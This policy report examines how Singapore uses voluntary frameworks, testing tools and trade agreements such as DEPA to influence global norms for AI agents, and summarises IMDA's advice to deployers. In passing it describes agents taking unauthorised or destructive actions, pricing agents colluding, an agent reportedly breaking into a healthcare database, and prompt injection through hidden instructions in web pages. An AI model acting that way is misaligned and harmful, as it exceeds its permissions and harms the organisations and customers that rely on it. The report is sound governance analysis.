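# How small jurisdictions use voluntary frameworks to shape global norms for AI agents

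## What are AI agents and voluntary frameworks, and who writes them in Singapore?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools, to achieve a user's goal. A chatbot can draft an email to a customer, but an agent can also send it, update the customer's record and issue a refund. Companies already use agents to write software, answer customers and automate office work, and governments are working out what to expect of them.

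In January 2026 Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, published a framework for the responsible use of AI agents, which no company has to follow. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) described it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. Singapore cannot make foreign companies or governments adopt its advice, but the ministry described its frameworks and testing tools as stepping stones towards a trustworthy AI ecosystem internationally.

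### The parts of an agent

Experts have not settled on a single definition of an AI agent. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), or the Agentic Framework. In it, the agency acknowledges the lack of agreement and instead describes an agent by its eight components.

Suppose a company uses an agent to repair faults in its software. The *model* is the agent's central language model, which processes the fault report and works out a response. *Instructions* are standing text in ordinary language that defines the agent's role and limits, for example by telling it to repair only the billing code. *Memory* holds information from earlier sessions or outside sources, such as notes on a similar fault last month. *Planning and reasoning* is the model's trained ability to break a task into steps. *Tools* let the agent act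 on other systems, for instance by opening a file, running a test or writing to a database. *Protocols* are standard ways for agents to communicate. The Model Context Protocol, from the AI company Anthropic, connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent Protocol connects agents to each other.

IMDA added *controls* and *logging and monitoring* to the list only in version 1.5, in May 2026. Controls include limits on what the agent may see or change, guardrails that check its behaviour before, during or after an action, and points at which it must wait for a person's approval. Logging and monitoring record what the agent did, so that somebody can trace a mistake afterwards.

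IMDA regards most of the risks as familiar. Agents have the security holes of ordinary software and the tendency of language models to make things up. But an agent that invents an inventory figure may also reorder stock based on it, whereas a chatbot would only mislead the reader.

IMDA separates two aspects of an agent's design that affect how much damage it can do. *Action-space* is the range of actions an agent can take, set by its tools and its permissions on them. An agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, cannot affect any other system. An agent with read access to a database can look up a record but cannot alter it. A computer use agent is at the wide end of the range because it operates an ordinary computer and browser by clicking and typing, so it can do whatever a person could do at the same screen. *Autonomy* is the degree to which an agent decides for itself how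 to pursue a goal. It depends on how closely the instructions prescribe each step and how often a person intervenes. A person may approve every action, approve only the critical ones, or watch and audit the record later.

IMDA illustrates the difference between action-space and autonomy with a software engineering agent. In the most restricted version, the agent can list files but needs approval to read them, and it cannot change files or go online. With more autonomy but still a small action-space, it can search and read any files it needs to diagnose a fault, but it cannot fix the fault. With a larger action-space and low autonomy, it can browse the web and modify files, but a person approves each step or a fixed procedure sets the order. When both are high, it browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases the repair to users on its own.

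IMDA lists the scope of an agent's actions among the factors that make a failure more severe, and the agent's autonomy among those that make a failure more likely. The *deployer*, the organisation that puts an agent to use, chooses both settings, whether it built the agent or bought it. IMDA wrote the framework for deployers.

### Soft law, binding law and assurance

The Agentic Framework is *soft law*, meaning guidance, standards and codes that set expectations but carry no legal penalty of their own. For example, IMDA advises deployers not to let an agent take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, but ignoring this advice is not in itself an offence. A *binding regime* is law or regulation that a public authority can enforce, such as the EU AI Act.

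Soft law usually operates alongside binding law. If the retailer's agent leaks customers' addresses, Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act still applies. MDDI (2026) told Parliament on 7 May that courts can also use contract and tort law (tort covers civil wrongs such as negligence) to decide who is liable for harm from AI. A deployer that ignores the framework can therefore still be liable for harm its agent causes.

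Much of Singapore's effort goes into *assurance*, meaning testing and review that should give others justified confidence in a system. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, has compared this to the way IKEA can tell customers that a sofa has survived 25,000 jumps, so they don't need to repeat the test themselves. Teo (2026) said in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* that AI users don't yet have this kind of reassurance, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to impose safety conditions themselves.

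The Tech for Good Institute, a Southeast Asian research organisation, sees assurance as a partial substitute for legislation. Its *Assurance as Infrastructure* says Singapore's approach rests on the premise that "demonstrable trust can do some of the work" of a general AI statute. IMDA is more cautious about its own tests, warning on its page *About artificial intelligence (AI)* that a system tested with its AI Verify toolkit may still carry risks or biases. Buyers must also decide for themselves what to do about a poor test result, whereas a statute can keep the product off the market.

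Guidance and tests can together shape a *norm*, a shared expectation about how agents should be built, tested or supervised, whether or not it is law. Norms matter most to governments with few other means of influence. In this report, a *small jurisdiction* is a state or self-governing territory whose market is too small for the threat of exclusion to make global firms change a product. The definition does not depend on wealth or technical skill, so Singapore counts as small even though it ranked third in the 2025 Global AI Index, which compares countries' investment, innovation and use of AI.

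Teo compares AI to aviation. Singapore doesn't make Boeing or Airbus aircraft, but it runs a major air hub, so it has to care how others build and maintain the planes. Singapore's leading role among small states is older than its interest in AI. It has convened the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 UN members, for more than 30 years, and has written an AI playbook for them with Rwanda.

### Who writes the guidance

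Several public bodies share the work, with MDDI setting overall policy.

- **IMDA** regulates telecommunications and media, promotes the digital economy, and writes the general AI frameworks and testing guides.
- **The AI Verify Foundation**, IMDA's not-for-profit subsidiary, develops open-source testing tools with companies around the world.
- **The Cyber Security Agency (CSA)** issues guidance on protecting AI systems, including agents, from attack.
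- **GovTech**, the Government Technology Agency, builds digital services for the public sector and tries out agents there.
- **The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS)**, the central bank and financial regulator, sets expectations for banks, insurers and other financial firms.
- **Singapore's AI Safety Institute** researches how to test and evaluate AI; the government gave this role to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, in 2024.

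Industry is closely involved in the process. When the AI Verify Foundation had about 60 general members, seven "premier" members set its strategic direction: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and the AI company Aicadium. By May 2026 the foundation had more than 250 corporate members, according to the Singapore government's *NAIS update*, a revision of the country's National AI Strategy. This large membership gives IMDA technical knowledge and a ready audience, and it also means that companies help shape the tests their own products may face.

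### From the 2019 framework to agents

The agent documents are the latest in a series that began in 2019. The table lists the main ones, drawing on IMDA, the Singapore government's strategy update and the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*.

| Date | Document or tool | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019; second edition January 2020 | Model AI Governance Framework | AI in private organisations generally: internal governance, human involvement, operations, communication with customers |
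| May 2022 | AI Verify (international pilot) | Technical tests and process checks against 11 principles, such as fairness and robustness |
| May 2024 | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI | Nine dimensions of trust in systems that produce text, images and other content |
| May 2024 | Project Moonshot | Open-source toolkit for testing language models and applications built on them |
| October 2024 | CSA's Guidelines on Securing AI Systems | Security of AI systems |
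| 2025 | GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework | Safety and security risks of agents |
| October 2025 | CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI (for consultation) | Security of agents |
| January 2026; version 1.5 May 2026 | Agentic Framework | Deployment of agents |
| 2026 | Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications | Five common risks, including hallucination and data leakage |
| October 2026 | Agentic Starter Kit | Testing of agents |

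Most of these additions responded to new kinds of AI. The original AI Verify could test models that sort items into categories or predict a number, but not generative AI. Project Moonshot added tests for generative AI two years later. IMDA treats the frameworks as drafts open to correction. Version 1.5 of the Agentic Framework came four months after the first version and incorporated feedback from more than 60 companies.

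### Why guidance and no general AI law

HSF Kramer, an international law firm, finds no AI-specific legislation in force in Singapore. *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the fullest account of that choice. In the speech, delivered in May, Teo said the government had no immediate plans for an overarching AI law, partly because existing law already covers many of the harms. The authorities can order a correction to a false online story regardless of how it was produced, and employers are responsible for biased hiring whether or not they use software. Where existing law falls short, amending it can be more efficient than writing a new one. For example, Singapore updated its Penal Code to deal with threats to distribute faked intimate images.

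Teo also argued for gathering evidence before making new laws. When manufacturers first sold cars to the masses, nobody understood all the risks or knew which measures would reduce them. She said research and practical trials would provide "a much stronger basis for new laws and regulations". She applied the same reasoning to agents in July 2026, saying that the errors and safety issues they raise are "honestly not completely well understood", as Young (2026) reported in *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*. She also sees a danger in acting too soon, because badly targeted rules would make citizens think they were protected when they were not.

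On this view, voluntary guidance is partly a way to try out rules. The government says in its strategy update that testing its assumptions through voluntary frameworks first has been useful, and that it will legislate "where necessary and effective". MDDI (2026) told Parliament on 7 July that sectoral guidelines may not demand compliance at the outset, but they give regulators feedback for later policy. The government also has an economic motive, because it wants Singapore to become a regional hub for AI testing and assurance, and companies are more likely to bring their systems to a place that leaves them room to experiment.

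The argument from existing law is strongest where a statute attaches to the outcome, as with the correction orders, and weaker for agents. A harmful action may involve a model developer, a software vendor and a deployer, none of whom chose it, and existing law may not make clear which of them is liable. MDDI accepted in its May reply that there might be accountability gaps and promised to study them. The argument from evidence is reasonable for a technology this young, but it has no obvious stopping point, and members of parliament have pressed the ministry to name one. Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger a move from the voluntary Agentic Framework to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) answered on 6 May that uses and safeguards were still evolving, and named no trigger. When Cai Yinzhou asked what standard of care applies to deployers, MDDI (2026) restated the framework's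 principles on 5 August and, on mandatory rules, referred to its July reply, which lists three considerations (how an organisation uses the technology, the nature of the harm, and whether existing measures work) but sets no threshold for any of them.

Singapore uses voluntary frameworks for AI agents, but it is not generally reluctant to legislate. It has passed a law against digitally manipulated content depicting election candidates, and another that requires online services to remove harmful images once notified. In both cases, the harm was specific and the government could say who had to do what.

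The official position on agents has slowly begun to change. MDDI (2025) told Parliament in October 2025 that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents, and that it was reviewing how to strengthen them. Members asked again a year later, after an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian healthcare database. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, replied in almost the same words (Elysia Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). But the May 2026 strategy update includes a commitment to assess the need for "horizontal AI legislation", a law that covers all sectors. Two years earlier, Teo had seen no immediate need for one. In September 2026 she raised the possibility of safety regulation (AsiaOne, *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation*, 2026), and by October the government was considering tighter safeguards for high-risk uses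 (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026).

In November Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, proposed a national registry in which anyone could check an agent's identity and authority. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aim. But she said the government would first work with industry and build on emerging standards, and then judge whether Singapore needs a registry (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

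## How can a small state influence rules beyond its borders?

The European Union can turn its regulations into global ones without negotiating with anyone. A foreign company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and following them everywhere is often cheaper than making two versions of a product. Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, named this process in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). Singapore cannot rely on this effect, so its guidance on AI agents has to spread in other ways.

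### What a small market lacks

*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) lists five conditions for a jurisdiction's rules to spread beyond its borders. The jurisdiction needs a market valuable enough that companies will pay to adjust rather than leave. It needs regulatory capacity, which is the expertise to write rules and the authority to punish companies that break them, if necessary by shutting them out of the market. It must prefer strict rules, because a company that meets the strictest standard has usually met the laxer ones too. It must regulate something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to its own consumers, rather than capital, which can leave for a country with lighter rules. Finally, companies must find it impractical or too expensive to treat each market differently, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

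When all five conditions hold, companies follow the EU rule worldwide even though other countries' laws stay the same. Bradford calls this the *de facto* Brussels effect. Sometimes a *de jure* effect follows, in which exporters that have already paid to comply lobby their own governments to adopt the rule, so that rivals selling only at home bear the same cost.

A small jurisdiction by definition lacks the large market that the first condition requires. Even the EU fails this condition in some industries. Its directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but affected Korean and Japanese carmakers, which sold many. Singapore has the expertise that regulatory capacity requires, but its agent guidance carries no penalty and so is not strict in Bradford's sense. The AI testing firms it hopes to attract could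 also move elsewhere fairly easily if its demands became heavy.

Non-divisibility, the difficulty of offering a different product in each country, does not depend on market size, but it applies only partly to agents. Training a separate model for each country would be expensive for a developer, but a deployer can change the same agent's settings to give it wide permissions in one country and narrow ones in another. Much of the advice in Singapore's Agentic Framework concerns such settings.

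Small jurisdictions are more often influenced by the Brussels effect than able to exert a similar influence. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), a critique of EU regulation from a technology policy institute, lists Bermuda among the places that have aligned their rules with European data rules. But Bradford does not claim that market power is the only path to common rules. Governments also negotiate them, and some willingly adopt stricter foreign rules. Bradford cites the political scientist Beth Simmons, who found that countries with lenient accounting standards had a reason to adopt stricter ones because doing so helped them attract foreign capital.

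### How norms spread without market power

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) explains how states come to share expectations that nobody can force on them. It describes the life of a norm in three stages.

A norm emerges when people with strong views about proper conduct persuade some governments to accept it. Finnemore and Sikkink call these people norm entrepreneurs. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and afterwards helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He used it to promote a treaty protecting medical staff and the wounded. Norm entrepreneurs usually need an organisation to work from and a way of describing the issue that makes existing practice look wrong.

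If enough states accept the norm, it *cascades*. Other governments adopt it faster, with little pressure from their own citizens, because they want to look legitimate, fit in with their peers and be well thought of. Finally, states *internalise* the norm and stop debating it. Professional training helps because engineers, lawyers or economists who learn a practice as students carry it into the agencies and companies that hire them.

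Women's suffrage spread slowly at first, then quickly. Twenty countries granted women the vote between the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest from such cases that a norm rarely begins to cascade, or spread rapidly, before about a third of all countries have adopted it, though they offer the figure tentatively and have no theory to explain it. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first countries to grant women the vote, and the United States and the United Kingdom followed ten to twenty years later, so a norm can start well away from the great powers.

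Other scholars have studied small states that promote norms as a deliberate strategy. Ingebritsen's *Norm Entrepreneurs* (2002) describes the Nordic countries as militarily weak and economically dependent, yet influential in environmental politics, conflict resolution and foreign aid. Björkdahl's *Ideas and Norms in Swedish Peace Policy* (2013) uses Sweden to explain why some small states choose this kind of diplomacy and how it gives them more influence than their size would suggest. *State Feminism Going Global* examines Norway's work for women's rights on the United Nations Peacebuilding Commission and considers four possible reasons why it seemed effective.

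These studies show that small states can influence international norms, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Scholars tend to pick countries already known for success, and many new norms never reach a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink mention the international temperance campaign, which failed even though many of the people who ran it also ran the campaign for women's suffrage. They also report that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm or promise legal equality. A rule about which databases an agent may write to lacks that moral appeal, so it is more likely to spread as good professional practice, the way an accounting method does.

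### Five routes, and how to tell influence from coincidence

Two governments that read about the same accident with an AI agent may both conclude that a person should approve irreversible actions. Their guidance will then look alike, although neither influenced the other. To establish influence, a researcher has to reconstruct who proposed what, when, and who had read it. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that norms prompt people to justify themselves, which gives researchers evidence. When the United States explained why it still needed land mines in Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them. Similarly, a government that explains why it departs from Singapore's advice has at least taken that advice seriously.

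*Company practice* is the route closest to the Brussels effect. Suppose a bank's Singapore office follows IMDA's advice on human approval. Head office sees fewer mistakes, or dislikes keeping two sets of procedures, and extends the practice to its branches in London and Jakarta. The bank may then ask other governments to expect the same of its competitors. Singapore does not threaten to exclude the bank for ignoring the advice, so the bank will do this only if it sees some benefit. Good evidence of Singapore's influence would be an internal policy that was written after the guidance, contains something found only in that guidance, and applies in countries where no regulator asked for it. If the bank already worked this way, or suggested the rule to IMDA, then the bank influenced the guidance.

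When governments copy each other's frameworks, the first to publish has an advantage. A ministry that has to address AI agents but has few specialists looks for a text to adapt. It may copy the definitions, headings and list of risks, and a third country may later copy its version. Broad agreement, for instance on human oversight, is weak evidence of copying, and arbitrary similarities are much stronger evidence, such as the same eight components of an agent in the same order or a repeated mistake. Acknowledgements and records of meetings between officials can confirm the link. Researchers also have to rule out a common source, such as an American document that both governments borrowed from.

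Standards bodies can obscure an idea's origin almost completely. A national delegation submits a draft, experts from other countries amend it over several meetings, and the members vote. Companies then adopt the standard because their customers want a certificate, often without knowing who wrote it. The best evidence of Singapore's influence would be committee records showing that its proposal survived into the final text when members had alternatives. A seat on the committee is much weaker evidence. Large technology companies make Singapore's influence harder to trace, since they can comment on IMDA's drafts and also send their own experts to the committee.

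Trade agreements spread wording between groups of countries because countries that join later accept the existing text and negotiators elsewhere reuse parts of it. If a provision works as intended, governments then change their domestic rules to match. To establish this influence, a researcher has to show both that the wording passed from one agreement to the next and that a country changed its rules or practice after joining. A country that already met the terms could join without changing anything.

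An agency releases a free *shared test*, developers run it and publish the results, and buyers start to compare products on that basis. Developers then improve whatever the test measures. In time the test may define a "safe" agent for a whole industry, even if no government requires it. Download counts are weak evidence of this influence, because people download many tools they never use. Stronger evidence would be foreign buyers writing the test into their contracts, or a developer changing an agent because it failed the test. The evidence is also more convincing if the test covers something that rival tests miss, since otherwise developers might have made the same changes without it.

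### A precedent: the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement

Singapore has already tried to influence AI rules through trade agreements. In June 2020 it signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) with Chile and New Zealand. According to the regulatory news service MLex, it was the world's first standalone digital economy agreement. It covers areas such as electronic invoicing, data transfers and consumer protection, and includes one article on AI.

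In Article 8.2 of the *Text of the DEPA*, published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, the parties recognise the importance of frameworks for the "trusted, safe and responsible use" of AI and the benefits of aligning them internationally. The parties "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks" for AI and, in doing so, shall endeavour to consider internationally recognised principles, including explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values.

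A duty to endeavour is weak because a government can meet it by making some effort. The agreement provides for arbitration, but an annex exempts four articles, including those on cross-border data transfers and the location of computing facilities. The AI article is not exempt, so one party could in principle bring a case against another over it, but the case would be hard to win. Regular reporting puts more practical pressure on governments. Each party must describe its progress in implementing the agreement at every meeting of the DEPA Joint Committee, which has decided to meet at least once a year.

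The source of the principles listed in Article 8.2 of the treaty is hard to trace. Their wording is closest to the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted in 2019 under the headings "human-centred values and fairness" and "transparency and explainability". But they also resemble Singapore's framework from the same year, which called for AI decisions to be explainable, transparent and fair, and for AI systems to be human-centric.

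DEPA has attracted more countries than its founders' size would suggest. South Korea joined in 2024, according to Marcasur's *Costa Rica Advances Toward Membership in Global Digital Trade Bloc*. Costa Rica applied in December 2022, its legislature approved membership by 53 votes to none in May 2026, and it became a party that September, as Murillo (2026) reported in *País se incorpora al Acuerdo de Asociación de Economía Digital*. Peru is close to joining. In January 2026, the *Joint press release on the substantive conclusion of discussions* from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade listed working groups on the applications of Canada, China and the United Arab Emirates, and further requests from El Salvador, Ukraine, Uruguay and Thailand.

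Three small economies wrote DEPA, and China and Canada have asked to join it, which is a real achievement. But the applicants want a trade agreement, and its AI article, Article 8.2, is a minor part of it. There is also little sign that membership changes what governments do. According to MLex, the working group on Peru concluded that the country's existing laws, policies and practices already showed that it could comply. The group on Costa Rica likewise found that the country had shown it could meet the requirements. This suggests that DEPA mostly gathers countries that are already willing and able to comply. A progress report in which a government said it had adopted an AI framework because of Article 8.2 would be stronger evidence of influence.

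DEPA may have had more influence on later agreements. On 14 November 2026, the members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, signed a binding digital economy agreement. It sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI, and will take effect 180 days after signing, according to *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026). Members that are ready can start particular projects and let others join later. During the talks, the EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025) proposed wording based on existing agreements and listed DEPA first among four models. This shows that DEPA was being put forward as a template, but the council is a business lobby and its proposals are not the negotiators' text. Singapore also took part in both negotiations, so similar provisions could reflect its own preferences rather than DEPA's influence.

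Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025) reports that only 2.5 per cent of trade agreements worldwide mention AI. It counts 14 such agreements in the Asia-Pacific, nine of them with provisions specifically on AI. Even rules that scholars class as relevant to AI often concern something else. Khorana and Mahate compare 16 agreements involving 50 countries across five areas: data privacy, cross-border data flows, open government, the location of computing, and domestic data infrastructure. None of these areas covers how much freedom a deployer should give an agent. Trade agreements can commit governments to having an AI framework, but so far they have done little to settle what it should contain.

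### Do small states only repackage other people's norms?

Sceptics may doubt that small states originate many international rules. According to Bradford, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that regulation converges when the great powers agree. When they disagree, rival standards appear and each power recruits allies. A small state can then do little more than choose a side and help publicise that side's standard.

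Sceptics can also draw on Finnemore and Sikkink's own theory, which holds that some states are critical to a norm because it cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain were critical to the ban on land mines because they produced mines, whereas a state that neither made nor used them was not. The companies that build the leading AI models are mostly American or Chinese, so Singapore is not a critical state for norms about how to build them. Large foreign firms also help to shape Singapore's tests and frameworks, so some of what it exports may have come from them.

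Singapore may also benefit from promoting AI principles even if doing so doesn't change any rules. Neumann and co-authors argue that the strategies small and middle powers such as Norway use to seek status can, under some conditions, support the existing international system. A country can earn a reputation for responsible AI by promoting principles that large states already accept.

A small state can write the detailed rules that general principles leave out. Governments can all agree on fairness and human oversight without telling a retailer when its agent may issue a refund unsupervised. Finnemore and Sikkink report arguments that clear and specific norms are more effective than vague ones. A norm for deployers can also spread without the states where the developers are based, because hospitals, banks and ministries in every country decide what their own agents may do. Even a great power's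 refusal does not necessarily stop a norm from spreading. Finnemore and Sikkink report that 124 states ratified the land mine treaty although the United States declined to support it.

This reply is convincing for the details of deployment but much less so for the design of the underlying models, which deployers cannot change. It also depends on timing, because a small state's text loses much of its appeal once the United States, the European Union or China publishes one that is equally specific. If the reply is right, Singapore's particular categories and procedures should appear in other countries' documents. Finding only the shared principles there would favour the sceptics' explanation.

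## What does Singapore's framework ask of organisations that deploy agents?

Singapore's most detailed advice on deploying agents is in version 1.5 of the Agentic Framework, which IMDA published on 20 May 2026 and updated on 5 June. In about 50 pages, the agency describes how agents can cause harm and groups its advice to deployers into four "dimensions": assessing and limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, putting technical controls in place, and helping users act responsibly. The wording is mild, and many recommendations are only steps that organisations "should consider".

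The four dimensions date from the January version, as MDDI's launch statement shows. Version 1.5 added coverage of the risks of several agents working together, new factors for assessing risk, ways to check that human reviewers are paying attention, and advice on choosing controls and managing changes. It also added 15 case studies, mostly from companies describing their own agents.

### The harms IMDA wants deployers to consider

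IMDA lists five types of harm. An *erroneous action* is a mistake, such as booking a medical appointment for the wrong date or writing code with a security hole. An *unauthorised action* goes beyond what the agent may do, such as proceeding without a person's approval when company policy requires it. A *biased or unfair action* might favour certain vendors in procurement or certain applicants for a job. In a *data breach*, the agent exposes or alters sensitive data because an attacker manipulates the agent or because the agent fails to recognise the data as sensitive. *Disruption to connected systems* includes deleting a company's live code or flooding another system with requests.

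The types overlap. For example, an agent that deletes customer records without the required approval has both acted without authority and disrupted a system. The overlap matters little in a checklist, but counting incidents by type would require stricter definitions.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a July 2026 assessment, contrasts this list of five harms with the EU AI Act, which sorts AI into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The assessment points out that Singapore's categories describe the bad results of a malfunction. An EU category determines which legal duties apply, but a deployer that identifies one of IMDA's harms still has to decide how serious it is and what to do about it.

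Several agents working together can make all five harms worse. They act too fast for a person to catch each mistake, and one agent's error becomes the next one's input. They also share memory and intermediate results, so sensitive data may reach a less secure agent. IMDA adds some problems that arise between agents:

- **Sprawl:** staff create more agents than anyone keeps track of, and older ones may not work properly with newer ones.
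- **Miscoordination:** two agents interpret the same request differently and work towards different goals.
- **Conflict:** a customer service agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks large refunds.
- **Collusion:** competing companies' pricing agents observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones, although nobody told them to.
- **Unpredictable behaviour:** a group of agents does something that tests of each agent alone would not have revealed.

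Researchers have studied collusion between simpler pricing algorithms, but IMDA says they are still working out how far multi-agent systems create new risks. A single deployer can do little about some of these risks. A retailer that manages its own refund agents well still cannot inspect a competitor's pricing agent.

### Assessing and limiting the risks

Under the first dimension, organisations start by deciding whether to use an agent at all, since software that follows fixed rules suits some tasks better. IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact (how bad a failure would be) and likelihood. The table lists IMDA's factors, with examples adapted from the framework.

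| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Customers' personal data |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reading a database | Changing it, or operating a whole computer |
| Reversibility | Impact | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the company |
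| Access to external systems | Both | Internal documents that trusted staff maintain | The open web |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Listing action points from a transcript | Applying a subtle data-sharing policy |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | In-house agent, fully visible | Vendor's agent, partly hidden |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working through steps in order | Several agents handing work to each other |

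Access to external systems increases both the impact and the likelihood of an agent's failure. The impact is greater because the agent can leak data to an outside service or overload it. Failure is also more likely because the agent reads material that strangers wrote, such as web pages, which can contain hidden instructions for it. Security researchers call this attack *prompt injection*.

IMDA added the last two factors in the table in version 1.5. The framework gives no weights or formula for combining the factors, so each deployer has to devise its own method.

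Dayos, a business automation company based in Singapore, provides the most complete example. It replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Before launch, it scored every type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to decide how much autonomy to give the agent.

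- **Tier 1, 60 per cent of tickets.** These are minor and fully reversible, such as password resets, access requests and status inquiries. The agent proposes a solution and the user confirms it or objects. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a selection of the agent's recorded reasoning biweekly.
- **Tier 2, 30 per cent.** These are moderately serious and only partly reversible, such as a failed connection between two programs. The agent checks the logs, identifies the probable cause and proposes a fix. A qualified engineer must approve the fix before the agent carries it out.
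- **Tier 3, 10 per cent.** These are serious and hard to reverse, such as security changes, changes to permissions and the release of new software to users. The agent does not touch them.

Out of every 100 tickets, engineers therefore approve or handle 40 and leave 60 to the agent. The method is easy to copy, but its results depend on how a company defines each type of ticket. Granting an access request can change somebody's permissions, yet Dayos puts access requests in tier 1 and permission changes in tier 3 without explaining how to tell them apart. Dayos also says it can correct tier 1 errors without lasting damage because every action is reversible, but reversing an action does not always undo its consequences. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, Dayos can reset it again, but the impostor may already have read confidential files.

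After choosing a use, the deployer limits what the agent can do. IMDA recommends *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. A coding assistant that already has the latest software documentation may not need to search the web, and an IT helpdesk agent does not need staff records. The deployer can also reduce the agent's autonomy by making it follow a set procedure, and should be able to take the agent offline if it malfunctions.

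Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, limits its agents to extracting information from tax submissions, property documents and similar papers, then drafting a memo on where a client's wealth came from. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they make no decisions about the client. Staff check the documents' figures partway through and approve the final memo. MSD, a pharmaceutical company, sorts agents into five levels of independence and applies heavier review at higher levels. By default, it also confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that software, because the vendor may not have tested them across several companies' systems.

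Least privilege only works if a system can identify the agent requesting access. If an agent uses an employee's login, the records may not show whether the employee or the agent deleted a file. IMDA therefore recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. The deployer should link each identity to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, keep all identities in a central register, and record whether the agent was acting independently or on someone's behalf. Permissions should expire after a set time or session, and the agent should not be able to pass them on. Users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

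Current identity systems cannot do all of this well. They are usually designed for one user with fixed permissions, but an agent may serve several employees with different permissions, or create other agents for parts of its task. IMDA presents its advice as an interim measure while companies develop better standards.

### Keeping people accountable

IMDA states that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. This can be hard to apply because many companies contribute to one agent. IMDA's simplified chain has model developers, platform providers, tool providers, system builders, deployers and end users. Version 1.5 separated platform providers from system builders, which matters when one company supplies the development software and another uses it to build, for example, a refund agent.

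Deployers should set out each party's obligations in contracts, including those on security, performance and data protection. They should also ask vendors what their agents can do, how they handle data and whether they record every tool call. If a vendor cannot provide enough information or control, IMDA suggests finding another product, building one in-house or giving the agent less to do. A large bank may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small retailer usually has to accept a vendor's standard contract, so its only practical choice may be to give the agent less to do.

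Inside the organisation, leaders set the permitted uses, product teams build and monitor the agent, security teams look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report problems. PwC Singapore, for example, gives each report-drafting agent a "use case owner", who has to confirm that the use is appropriate and that people are overseeing it. Staff who use the drafts must check and approve them.

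No company can have a person check every step of every agent, so IMDA recommends approval *checkpoints* before high-stakes or irreversible actions. High-stakes actions include editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision, and irreversible ones include making a payment or permanently deleting data. Unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, should also trigger a check. Users may add their own checkpoints, such as approval for any purchase above a chosen amount.

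Approval requests should be short and explain the risk, because few people will read pages of raw logs. The reviewer can approve or reject a simple action, but it may be better to let them edit a complicated plan. The deployer can require a written reason for a high-risk action. If no supervisor is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

Even a well-placed checkpoint fails if the reviewer approves everything. People tend to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well for a while (*automation bias*), and frequent alerts tire them. Version 1.5 suggests two measurements to detect careless approval. The *override rate* is how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposal, and a very low rate may mean they are approving proposals without checking them. The *response time* is how long they take, and a very short time may mean they are not reading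 the request. Deployers can also look for reviewers whose results differ sharply from their colleagues'.

Suppose one employee spends four seconds on each of 500 proposed refunds and rejects two, an override rate of 0.4 per cent, while colleagues spend a minute on each and reject 4 per cent. The difference justifies a closer look but does not prove carelessness, since the employee may have received easier cases. A low rate across the whole team could also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. To find out, the retailer would have to recheck some of the approved refunds. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight but does not say what override rate or review time should cause concern.

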